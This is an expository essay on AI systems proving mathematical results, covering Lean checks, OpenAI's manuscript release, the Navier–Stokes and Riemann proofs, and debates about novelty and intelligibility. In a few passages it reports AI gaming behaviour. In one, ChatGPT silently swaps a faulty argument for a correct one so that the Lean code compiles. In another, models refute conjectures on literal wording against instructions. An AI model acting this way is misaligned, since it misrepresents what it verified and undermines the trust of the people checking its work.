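For the Riemann hypothesis, the amount was small. The statement was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof, and experts had examined it, so he could not have worded it to suit himself. It is one line long and applies to every *s* at which the zeta function is zero, except 1 and the numbers −2(*n* + 1) for natural numbers *n*. The "+ 1" is there because *n* can be 0, which is also the source of the error in the misstated Fermat theorem.

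Sutherland also found a way to test the statement without relying on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. According to KIberblick, he combined Alpöge's proof with a separate formal proof of two known consequences of the hypothesis, due to Guy Robin and Jeffrey Lagarias. Lagarias's says that for every positive whole number *n*,

σ(*n*) ≤ *H*ₙ + exp(*H*ₙ) log *H*ₙ

where σ(*n*) is the sum of the divisors of *n*, and *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. For *n* = 6, the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 12, and the right-hand side is about 12.83. Anyone can read this inequality and test it for small numbers. The combined proof passed all the checks.

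Even so, someone who reads only the headline may think the code proves more than it does. Alpöge's files also prove a result called the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but Sutherland specifies that this covers only one family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. Some mathematicians use the name for a wider class.

Other statements take far more reading. Buzzard describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Just stating it takes over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines define the groups on the list, and Buzzard had met nobody who had checked the definitions of the most unusual groups.

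He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a mistake in a definition had removed a group from the list, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false. The proof is weaker evidence against the opposite mistake, since a definition that lets in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove.

Statement matching can fail on a large scale. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, examined one of the books and found that none of the target statements were accurate, although Meta had counted 56% of them as done. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to compare the code with the books.

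Sometimes the original problem is unclear. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. Erdős had posed the problem in more than one form, and this version was easier than the one specialists cared about.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 722 papers on 6 October 2026 made all these difficulties more pressing, because no community of experts can read that many in a few weeks. OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians on how to publish the results. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

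In its notes on the release, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them.

On 7 October, a day after release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two had taken from the first, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted repairs to 14 other manuscripts. They regard such repairs as normal for new research.

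The three withdrawals show why errors matter more when papers depend on one another. One of the best-known results in the release concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can always decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof that no such algorithm exists uses two other results from the release, so a referee who finds no mistake in the 62 pages would still have to examine the two papers that prove them. If, for illustration, each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%.

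Leech and colleagues found complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results, but said that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard examined the 290 theorems with Lean code and found that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture. Buzzard calls the corollary impressive in its own right, but a reader who sees only that the paper comes with checked code might think Lean had verified the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it had. Buzzard suspects that the company published before some of the formal proofs were finished. He had no reason to expect the remaining code to fail his tests, but nobody had run them for many of the papers.

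A result about the zeta function is at the other extreme. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at each edge of the region where the remaining zeros lie. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's zeta function, so there is little room for a mismatch, and someone outside OpenAI repeated the check. Six weeks later, Alpöge's proof that the remaining zeros all have a real part of 1/2 confirmed the result in a different way.

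### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean code

A paper can be unreliable even when its main theorem has a correct Lean proof. The Navier–Stokes problem was whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI released a written proof that blow-up can happen, together with Lean code.

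Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that the theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. They object that the Lean code does not follow the written argument, so checking the code gives no assurance that the written argument is correct. They do not claim that it is wrong.

They demonstrate the problem on a small scale with

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

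and the claim that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof based on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where *p* is 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1) instead, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took this as a check of the original proof would be mistaken. An AI system that has to keep trying until the code compiles will tend to repair or replace whatever doesn't work.

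In the Navier–Stokes paper, Bastounis and colleagues compared two steps with the code. One step concerns a smooth function *F* on a torus, the surface one gets by joining the opposite edges of a square. The operator *N* takes the derivative in a fixed direction, and *N*⁻¹ undoes it. Writing ‖*F*‖ₘ for the largest value of *F* and its derivatives up to order *m*, the two versions are:

| | Estimate |
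|---|---|
| Written proof | ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄ |
| Lean code | ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅ |

Here *C* and *K* are constants that depend on *m*. The Lean version is weaker because it needs five extra derivatives of *F* instead of four.

The other step limits the effect of pressure in an argument that two solutions must be the same. The written proof bounds this effect using one quantity that describes the difference between the solutions. The Lean proof splits the expression differently and uses other inequalities. Its bound also involves a second quantity, and neither bound can simply replace the other.

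A mismatch between a paper and its Lean proof can be harmless, as a hand check of the first example shows. *F* is a sum of waves, each with a frequency *k* that is a pair of whole numbers. Applying *N*⁻¹ enlarges a wave by a factor of at most about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives enlarges it by about |*k*|ᵐ. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its wave of frequency *k* has a size of at most about 1/|*k*|ᵐ⁺⁴. The product of these three factors is 1/|*k*|³, and in two dimensions its sum over all nonzero frequencies is finite because the exponent is greater than 2. So four extra derivatives are enough, as the paper claims. The Lean proof uses a fifth, which is always available because a smooth function has derivatives of every order.

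OpenAI could also reply that it described the code as a formalisation of the *results* in its paper and did not promise to reproduce every argument. Buzzard's four questions also concern only the theorem, so a paper whose Lean code passes them all may still contain mistakes. Bastounis and colleagues are right that the paper needs refereeing like any other. Refereeing matters to mathematicians who want to reuse one of the paper's intermediate results, because Lean may have checked a different one.

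In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow had anticipated the difficulty. He thought it much easier to establish that Lean has proved a well-known conjecture than that it has proved a particular lemma in a preprint. Many experts will look at the statement of a famous problem, but a lemma may get a single referee who doesn't know Lean.

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They imagine a textbook that defines a number as the smallest one for which a certain equation has no solution. If the equation always has a solution, the number doesn't exist. But Lean's usual function for finding a smallest number returns 0 in that case, so the code compiles and the mistake goes unnoticed. Deciding for every equation of this kind whether the number exists is harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether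 any given computer program will ever stop. They conclude that no system can always decide correctly when to refuse to translate.

This limit applies to a system that has to handle every possible text. No general method solves the halting problem either, yet programmers often prove that a particular program stops. So the argument does not rule out comparing OpenAI's paper with its code line by line, although Bastounis and colleagues found this very slow even for two steps.

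Williams reported that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 20 November 2026. A stronger theorem implies the weaker one, so their proof supports OpenAI's conclusion, but it cannot show whether the intermediate steps in OpenAI's paper are correct.

### Whether it is new

A proof checker cannot show whether a result is new. Someone has to search the literature, and a search that finds nothing may have missed a paper that already contains the result.

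Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists over a thousand problems posed by Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 previously unsolved problems on the list and made progress on 11 others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. Bloom marks a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

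The solutions in those papers answered the problems on the website and may have been correct, but GPT-5 had not produced them. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had promoted the results, confirmed that the model had only found existing solutions and said this was still valuable because searching the literature is hard. A paper with the solution may use different terms from the problem, be in another language, or prove the result only in passing.

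Cases are harder when a model does write its own proof. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved Erdős problem 281, which had no known published solution. Soon afterwards, a reader of Bloom's website noticed that the result follows from two much older theorems, one of which Harold Davenport and Erdős had published in 1936. Apparently nobody had combined them to solve the problem. Whether GPT-5.2 Pro's solution was new depends on whether an easy consequence of published work counts as already known.

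An earlier solution is much more likely to have been overlooked if few specialists ever worked on the problem, as with some of those in Bloom's list. By contrast, nobody could have published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis unnoticed, because so many people were watching for one.

Records have become more precise since these episodes. Tao maintains a public page on AI contributions to the Erdős problems, which separates solutions that AI produced largely on its own from those that people and AI reached together. It has other categories for AI solutions that turned out to have a published predecessor, for literature searches, and for formal proofs of known results. Entries move between categories when somebody finds an older paper. The page also includes a warning that a problem may count as open only because few people have looked for an answer.

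## What a solved open problem shows about the solver

A system that solves an open problem cannot have copied a published solution, unless everyone else overlooked it. It may still have succeeded for reasons other than understanding. It may have made so many attempts that one was likely to work, adapted the proof of a similar result, searched far more widely than a person could, or relied on ideas from the people who ran it.

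Weighing these explanations requires asking about selection, novelty and autonomy. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the successes people hear about differ systematically from the whole set of attempts. Novelty is how far a solution's ideas go beyond published ones. Autonomy is the degree to which the system reached the result without human ideas, hints or choices.

### Successes and attempts

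OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model behind its October 2026 release and reported results on 372 of them. According to Leech and colleagues, it called 63% of these results full solutions and another 27% solutions of special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. The mathematician Henry Wilton, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), objected that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. Readers can roughly estimate the failure rate from the total of 4,000, but they can't tell from it how OpenAI selected the problems.

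There is no such total for the ten major results that OpenAI announced in August. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a company statement that the tokens needed to find those solutions would have cost about $2,000. That figure may not include tokens spent on problems the model failed to solve. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried.

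A low success rate makes some successes much less impressive. Suppose a solver guesses final answers and is right one time in 20. It will get about 200 of 4,000 problems right, and anyone who sees only those 200 will badly overestimate it. A long proof is much harder to produce by luck. If a proof has 100 steps and a solver without guidance has ten options at each, its chance of choosing correctly every time is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. With 4,000 attempts, the chance is still only about 4 in 10⁹⁷. These numbers are invented, but no realistic number of failures on other problems would make luck a plausible explanation for a deep proof.

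Given the model's low success rate, a mathematician who gives it a similar problem should expect it to fail, even if its best proof is brilliant. Comparing the failures with the solved problems could also show what the solved ones have in common, but OpenAI would have to publish the failures first.

A solver can also make many attempts at a single problem. Leech and colleagues estimate that the October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which is too little for thousands of agents working together. The proof that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8 was an exception and did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure.

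Naming the problem in advance is one protection against selection effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, makes this point about the Riemann hypothesis in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He argues that people had for decades named the hypothesis as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI, whereas before November one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Even this success came after an unsuccessful attempt on the hypothesis, in which Claude found, as a by-product, a weaker result about the zeta function that Anthropic published in August.

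Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes announced breakthroughs as an existence proof, meaning that they show AI *can* make important contributions but leave other questions open. Epoch AI has drawn up a list of problems in advance, called FrontierMath: Open Problems, which had 50 problems by the end of July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, contributors rate how important a solution would be and estimate how many mathematicians have seriously tried to find one. In August, Understanding AI counted three of the 50 as solved by AI, mostly less interesting ones.

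### A random sample of conjectures

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, an October 2026 study by Helen Jenne and colleagues, sampled problems instead of hand-picking them. Their dataset, OpenConjecture, collects conjectures from mathematics papers posted since February 2026. They removed those that a language model judged already settled, drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each.

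GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 conjectures, with access to the source papers and web search. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the ones still unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that Sol Pro did not resolve. The two later models saw the earlier failed attempts but had no web search. Nobody gave the models mathematical advice on individual problems. The median cost of an attempt was under $2.

| Model | Conjectures tried | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Unresolved |
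|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |
| Total | 200 | 70 | 55 | 75 |

A fresh copy of the model that produced each solution reviewed it. About 105 of the 125 solutions (84%) passed, which is just over half of the full sample. Jenne's team warns against reading this as a rate of newly solved open problems, because no experts checked the solutions and a model reviewing its own work may repeat its mistakes.

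Many of the solutions were also mathematically slight. The reviewing models classed about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. The rest were standard constructions. In the third round, five of the six counterexamples needed a less obvious modification of known ingredients.

Other counterexamples relied on a gap in the wording. Suppose an author conjectures that *p*² − 1 is a multiple of 24 for every prime *p*. This is false for 2 and 3, since 2² − 1 = 3 and 3² − 1 = 8. But the author probably meant primes above 3, for which the claim is true. For these primes, *p* − 1 and *p* + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so their product, *p*² − 1, is a multiple of 8. One of them is also a multiple of 3, so the product is a multiple of 24.

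In the study, a model refuted one conjecture with a single-point graph, which it labelled a "literal counterexample". The models often explained how to reword the conjecture to exclude their example. In such cases, the model could apparently identify what the authors might have meant, but it refuted the literal statement despite instructions to interpret the conjecture as the authors intended.

Nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that someone had settled in a later paper, and only three of those nine included an independent argument. A conjecture that was open when its author wrote it down may have a published solution by the time a model with web search tries it.

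### The most-discussed problems

The results look very different for famous problems. djbinder's LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Many people had long tried and failed to solve these problems, so few of the problems can have had a ready-made solution.

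Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This contradicts the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples, although they made up 56% of the proposed solutions in OpenConjecture.

The difference probably comes from the problems. Whoever poses a new conjecture may have tested it on only a few examples, so it may well be false for a simple reason. A famous conjecture holds for the standard examples, and generations of readers have corrected its wording. The proportion of counterexamples is therefore a poor guide to a solver's strengths unless we also know how many of the conjectures were false.

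Neither count gives a general success rate, because OpenConjecture includes many problems that hardly anyone has tried, and djbinder's count does not show how many times AI systems failed. But together they make it hard to argue that the successes of 2026 came only from easy problems.

### Knowledge, search and "nose"

In August 2026 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers tried to work out what the solved problems had in common. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026), he started from two advantages of language models. They know a great deal of mathematics, and they are fast enough to make many unsuccessful attempts before finding a solution. He therefore expected them to do best where the right method is to try many ideas, none especially new, until one works. He expected people to keep an advantage, at least for a while, where the solver has to keep digging deeper into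 one problem.

Gowers thinks people have a "nose" for whether they are making progress, which lets them abandon most routes early. Suppose a proof takes 12 steps with ten options at each, giving 10¹² possible routes. Someone who can reliably discard all but two options at each step has only 2¹² = 4,096 routes to try. A machine without this ability that examines a million times as many routes as a person gains only six more steps, because each step multiplies the number of routes by ten.

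His own conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro suggested that it was worse than a mathematician at judging which approaches were promising. It often reported that it had reduced a problem to a narrower question. This sounded encouraging at first, but after five such reductions there was still no progress. Jenne's team similarly found that unresolved attempts typically contained five to eight proved statements and seemed almost finished, but longer attempts were no more likely to lead to a solution in the next round.

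This account fits the Jacobian counterexample reasonably well. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) attributes the result to learned intuition and extensive computer search. That explanation is compatible with some understanding, since even a wide search needs guidance to avoid the far larger number of hopeless routes. Gowers doubts whether the guidance is as good as a person's.

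Gowers says a language model's proof would convince him if it were as surprising as the 2016 solution to the cap-set problem, hard to find by accident, and natural with hindsight. The problem asks how many points one can choose in a space where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 without three of them lying on a line. The mathematicians who solved it used a method completely unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and others soon found new uses for it.

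### New constructions and old tricks

Gowers wrote before the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI's October release and the Riemann proof. In May, Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that the systems mostly reused techniques from the literature. Some of the autumn results are harder to describe this way.

One is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient method can do slightly better than a standard approximation unless a large class of apparently intractable problems is easy. Attempts to prove it use codes, which spread a message over many positions so that a test can detect tampering by reading only a few. The best-known code, the long code, records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the message. If there are ten possible messages, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024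 answers.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read OpenAI's proof on the night of its release. She found that it used neither the long code nor another existing code, the short code. *The Mathocalypse*, by her husband (Aaronson, 2026), quotes her as saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built recursively. This was her first impression of a paper she found almost unreadable, and she still thinks a proof with a more natural code may exist. But if she is right about the code, the model cannot have got it by adapting the usual construction.

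Other results used familiar tools in new settings. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in two October solutions. The trick replaces a curved space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run behaviour in moving systems. He told Proofs and Prompts that the two problems "could not be farther apart" and called the solutions "deeply creative". The 7/8 result for the zeta function also relied heavily on existing methods. Leech and colleagues note that the paper contains a new sieve but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

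A solution can show understanding without being new, since most people who understand Euclid's proof have never devised a proof of their own. Novelty matters here because it is evidence against recall. If nothing similar has been published, the argument cannot be a lightly adapted copy, though the solver could still have found it through a wide search. The First Proof referees' reports on new arguments likewise count against copying but do not rule out search.

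### Different kinds of invention

Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that mathematical creativity consists of several abilities, and that being good at one does not imply being good at the others. The paper distinguishes four sources of new mathematics:

- Formalising a practice, as when Alan Turing turned a clerk following written rules into a mathematical object, the Turing machine.
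- Borrowing from science, as when Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai took entropy from physics and used it to tell abstract systems apart.
- Solving a particular problem, either by finding an object that settles it or by developing a new theory, as Évariste Galois did to explain which equations have solutions in terms of roots.
- Connecting distant fields, either by noticing a link between known quantities or by inventing the machinery that links them.

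According to Gangloff, current systems recombine known moves and search among objects of a kind the problem already specifies. This works for finding a counterexample or noticing a correlation. Galois had to introduce a new kind of object, the group of an equation, and Gangloff thinks more computing time would not enable current systems to do that.

Jenne's team found a little evidence for this. Of the 410 responses in their study, 340 contained no new definitions. But most short proofs don't need new definitions, whoever writes them, so this is only weak evidence about what the models could do.

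Gangloff's argument assumes that current systems only recombine existing ideas. Gangloff infers this from their successes up to August and acknowledges that it is a bet. A system would disprove it by proposing a new category of object that later proved fruitful. The code in the Unique Games proof may not qualify, because it is a new example of a known category. Gangloff suggests that a new concept should be short and help prove other results, and it may take years to see whether it does help. Until then, a critic can describe almost any success as recombination, since every new definition is made of existing parts.

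### What a claim of autonomy requires

An AI company that says its system solved a problem alone should disclose the prompts and the full transcripts. It should also explain what its staff knew and decided along the way. OpenAI's October release included the prompts for only ten proofs, along with summaries of the model's attempts at those problems.

Even a short hint can greatly reduce the search for a proof. If a mathematician picks one of 1,000 plausible approaches, the solver doesn't have to try the other 999. Several small choices have the same effect. Someone who picks the right one of four directions, five times over, has reduced the search by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024 without supplying any of the proof.

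The Navier–Stokes result shows how much there can be to disclose. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 "autonomous" agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The details in this table come from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026):

| What readers need to know | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
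| How people stated the problem | Some groups of agents received versions that would lead to a proof of smoothness, and others received versions that would lead to a disproof |
| What people decided | After the agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution |
| What guidance followed | Staff used the coding agent Codex to combine the groups' best insights, and the successful group received such guidance |
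| How much the system searched | The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens |
| What outside information was available | The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and staff had heard that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems |

Giving the two versions to different groups was good practice because it did not reveal to the agents which answer to expect. People chose to concentrate on Navier–Stokes based on what the agents had already achieved. The agents' guidance drew on their own intermediate results, so it may not have contained any human mathematics. The result was therefore neither the response to a single prompt nor a proof that people had largely planned.

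### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort concerned Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Working privately, they had used several companies' models to show that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up under a smooth outside force. They had not solved Navier–Stokes, so they had no complete solution for OpenAI to copy. But believing that a solution exists can affect which problem people choose and how long they persist.

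Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used OpenAI's Codex in their work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) asks whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that the company had used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. According to the magazine, OpenAI solved its Euler problem very differently from the pair, but its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs.

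OpenAI recognises that other researchers were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force, while its own agents solved the version without one. It says that nobody looked at the researchers' work before its release and that OpenAI accessed no specific user data. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the researchers' use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

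The dispute affects what the solution shows about the solver's understanding, as well as who gets credit. An open problem has no published solution for a model to have learned from, but researchers may have typed a promising approach into a chatbot months before anyone publishes it. A similar method is weak evidence that this happened, because both groups could have started from the same literature. Buckmaster credits the basic idea of his and Alpöge's approach to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

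### Alpöge's account of working with Claude

In his announcement of the Riemann proof, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge divides the credit in more detail. He says he was trying to combine two very different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". He thought one of its suggestions, about how many times to repeat a certain construction, would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. He calls the whole argument a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis.

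If this account is accurate, Claude did much more than carry out instructions, but Alpöge supplied part of the plan. The account is his own recollection, written within days, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from the AI, and it relies heavily on the human authors' accounts. It rejected one case in which an author thought it practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Alpöge's proof would probably fail this standard too. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has a similar difficulty. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI, and the institute has not decided who should receive the money, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

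Researchers could replace some of this testimony with an experiment. They would rerun the system from the same starting point, leaving out one human hint at a time, to see which hints it needs. For the Riemann hypothesis, they would need the version of Claude that Alpöge used, without web access, because a later model could have learned from the published proof and a model with web access could look it up.

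## Proofs that no human understands

When Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody could fully explain it. Mathematicians soon knew the hypothesis was true, but they did not understand why.

A small puzzle shows what is missing in such a case. Someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover those squares if each domino covers two neighbouring ones?

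A computer could try every arrangement of 31 dominoes on a chessboard missing two opposite corners and find that none works. That settles the question for this board, but not for a 10 × 10 board or a chessboard missing two other squares. A more general proof uses the colours of the squares. Each domino covers one black and one white square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes cannot cover it. This argument also works for any board with an even number of squares per side, and for any two missing squares of the same colour.

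### From the four-colour theorem to Thurston

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that a smallest map needing five colours would contain at least one arrangement of regions from a very long list. They used a computer to show that none of these arrangements can occur in such a map, so no such map exists. The computer's calculations were too long for anyone to check by hand.

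The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it and verify it themselves. He thought the Appel–Haken proof had a gap, which the computer had filled with something more like an experiment than a deduction. The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. As Enayat (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, Wittgenstein required that people be able to reproduce a proof and recognise the copy as the same proof, even if it was long or difficult. Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko that surveyability depends on the reader. There are many proofs that students cannot follow, but nobody rejects those proofs for that reason.

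A proof can be surveyable without explaining anything, as with McKay's very short proof of Cauchy's theorem. Making a proof more certain does not necessarily make it more explanatory. In 2005 Georges Gonthier verified a later version of the four-colour proof with a proof assistant, which removed most of the remaining doubt about the theorem but did not show why four colours are enough.

Yehuda Rav argued in 1999 that the value of a proof lies largely in its methods, concepts and links to other problems. He imagined a machine that could decide whether any mathematical statement is true. We could use such a machine to find out that dominoes cannot cover the cut chessboard, but we would not learn to prove it by looking at the colours of the squares.

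In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) gives the example of Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of degree five or higher. Galois later connected the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Klainerman says mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

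William Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". By that standard, an unreadable proof of a famous theorem achieves little until someone explains it.

### The reception of the Riemann proof

In his announcement, Alpöge said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that this figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. Alpöge added that most of them were probably unnecessary. Reading them all at 30 pages a day would take about five and a half years.

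On the day of the release, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine predicted that if the code passed its checks, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Kakaes's report, in which the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The prediction came true within a day, when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof and said they looked forward to work that would help explain its new ideas.

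Brian Conrad of Stanford told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026, *Initial Thoughts on RH*), disagreed and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. He thinks Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Borrowing an analogy from Daniel Litt, he compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing a proof in the Library of Babel, an imaginary library of every possible book. He wrote that mathematicians can all try to read the book now that they have it. Calegari later agreed with a reader that the analogy made Alpöge's part sound too passive.

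Mathematicians have started to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it.

### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs must be intelligible and shareable. Together with their earlier essay, *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), their argument goes roughly as follows:

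1. Proofs have a special status because they give people reasons to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. In principle, a reader can check a proof alone.
2. A proof can do this only if people can understand it and share it with one another.
3. A computer can confirm that a formal proof is correct even if nobody understands it.
4. This hardly mattered in the past, because nobody could produce an enormously complicated formal proof without first grasping some of its main ideas. With AI, people now can.
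5. A formal proof that nobody understands is therefore not yet a proof in the full sense.

They also hold that intelligible proofs are not enough if they are incomplete, and they cite Thurston himself as an example. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that his incomplete proofs of a major theorem in geometry had become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration" for others.

The second premise is the most doubtful. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can run several independent checkers on the Riemann proof and need not take Alpöge's word for anything. They must trust the software and hardware, but these are probably more reliable than a tired referee. A formal proof can therefore give someone sufficient reason to believe a theorem without showing them why it is true. De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that a Lean proof secures certainty. Whether certainty is enough to make something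 a proof remains in dispute, and depends on what mathematicians want proofs for.

Mathematicians also take long human proofs on trust. A reader of Calegari's blog pointed out that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups, yet mathematicians accept it. Klainerman's work with colleagues on the stability of black holes runs to well over 2,000 pages. The Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky, who found mistakes in his own published papers, said that a difficult technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail". Paulson, Schleicher and colleagues note that some proofs have become so hard to understand that leading mathematicians have asked for formal verification of their own work.

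De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians often have to trust one another, but insist that a reader could in principle check the proof. The classification also differs from Alpöge's proof in that each part had an author who understood it and could answer questions about it. When Alpöge released his proof, he had not mastered large parts of it, and nobody else had read them.

A third reply is that people can extract the understanding later. If they can, an unreadable proof is unfinished, and the question is how much work remains.

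### Tao's five stages

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, divides this work into five stages. Applied to the Riemann hypothesis, they look like this:

| Stage | What happens | The Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Someone finds a proof | Done |
| Verification | People or programs confirm that it is correct | Done in Lean |
| Exposition | The authors explain it clearly | Alpöge has promised a proper paper |
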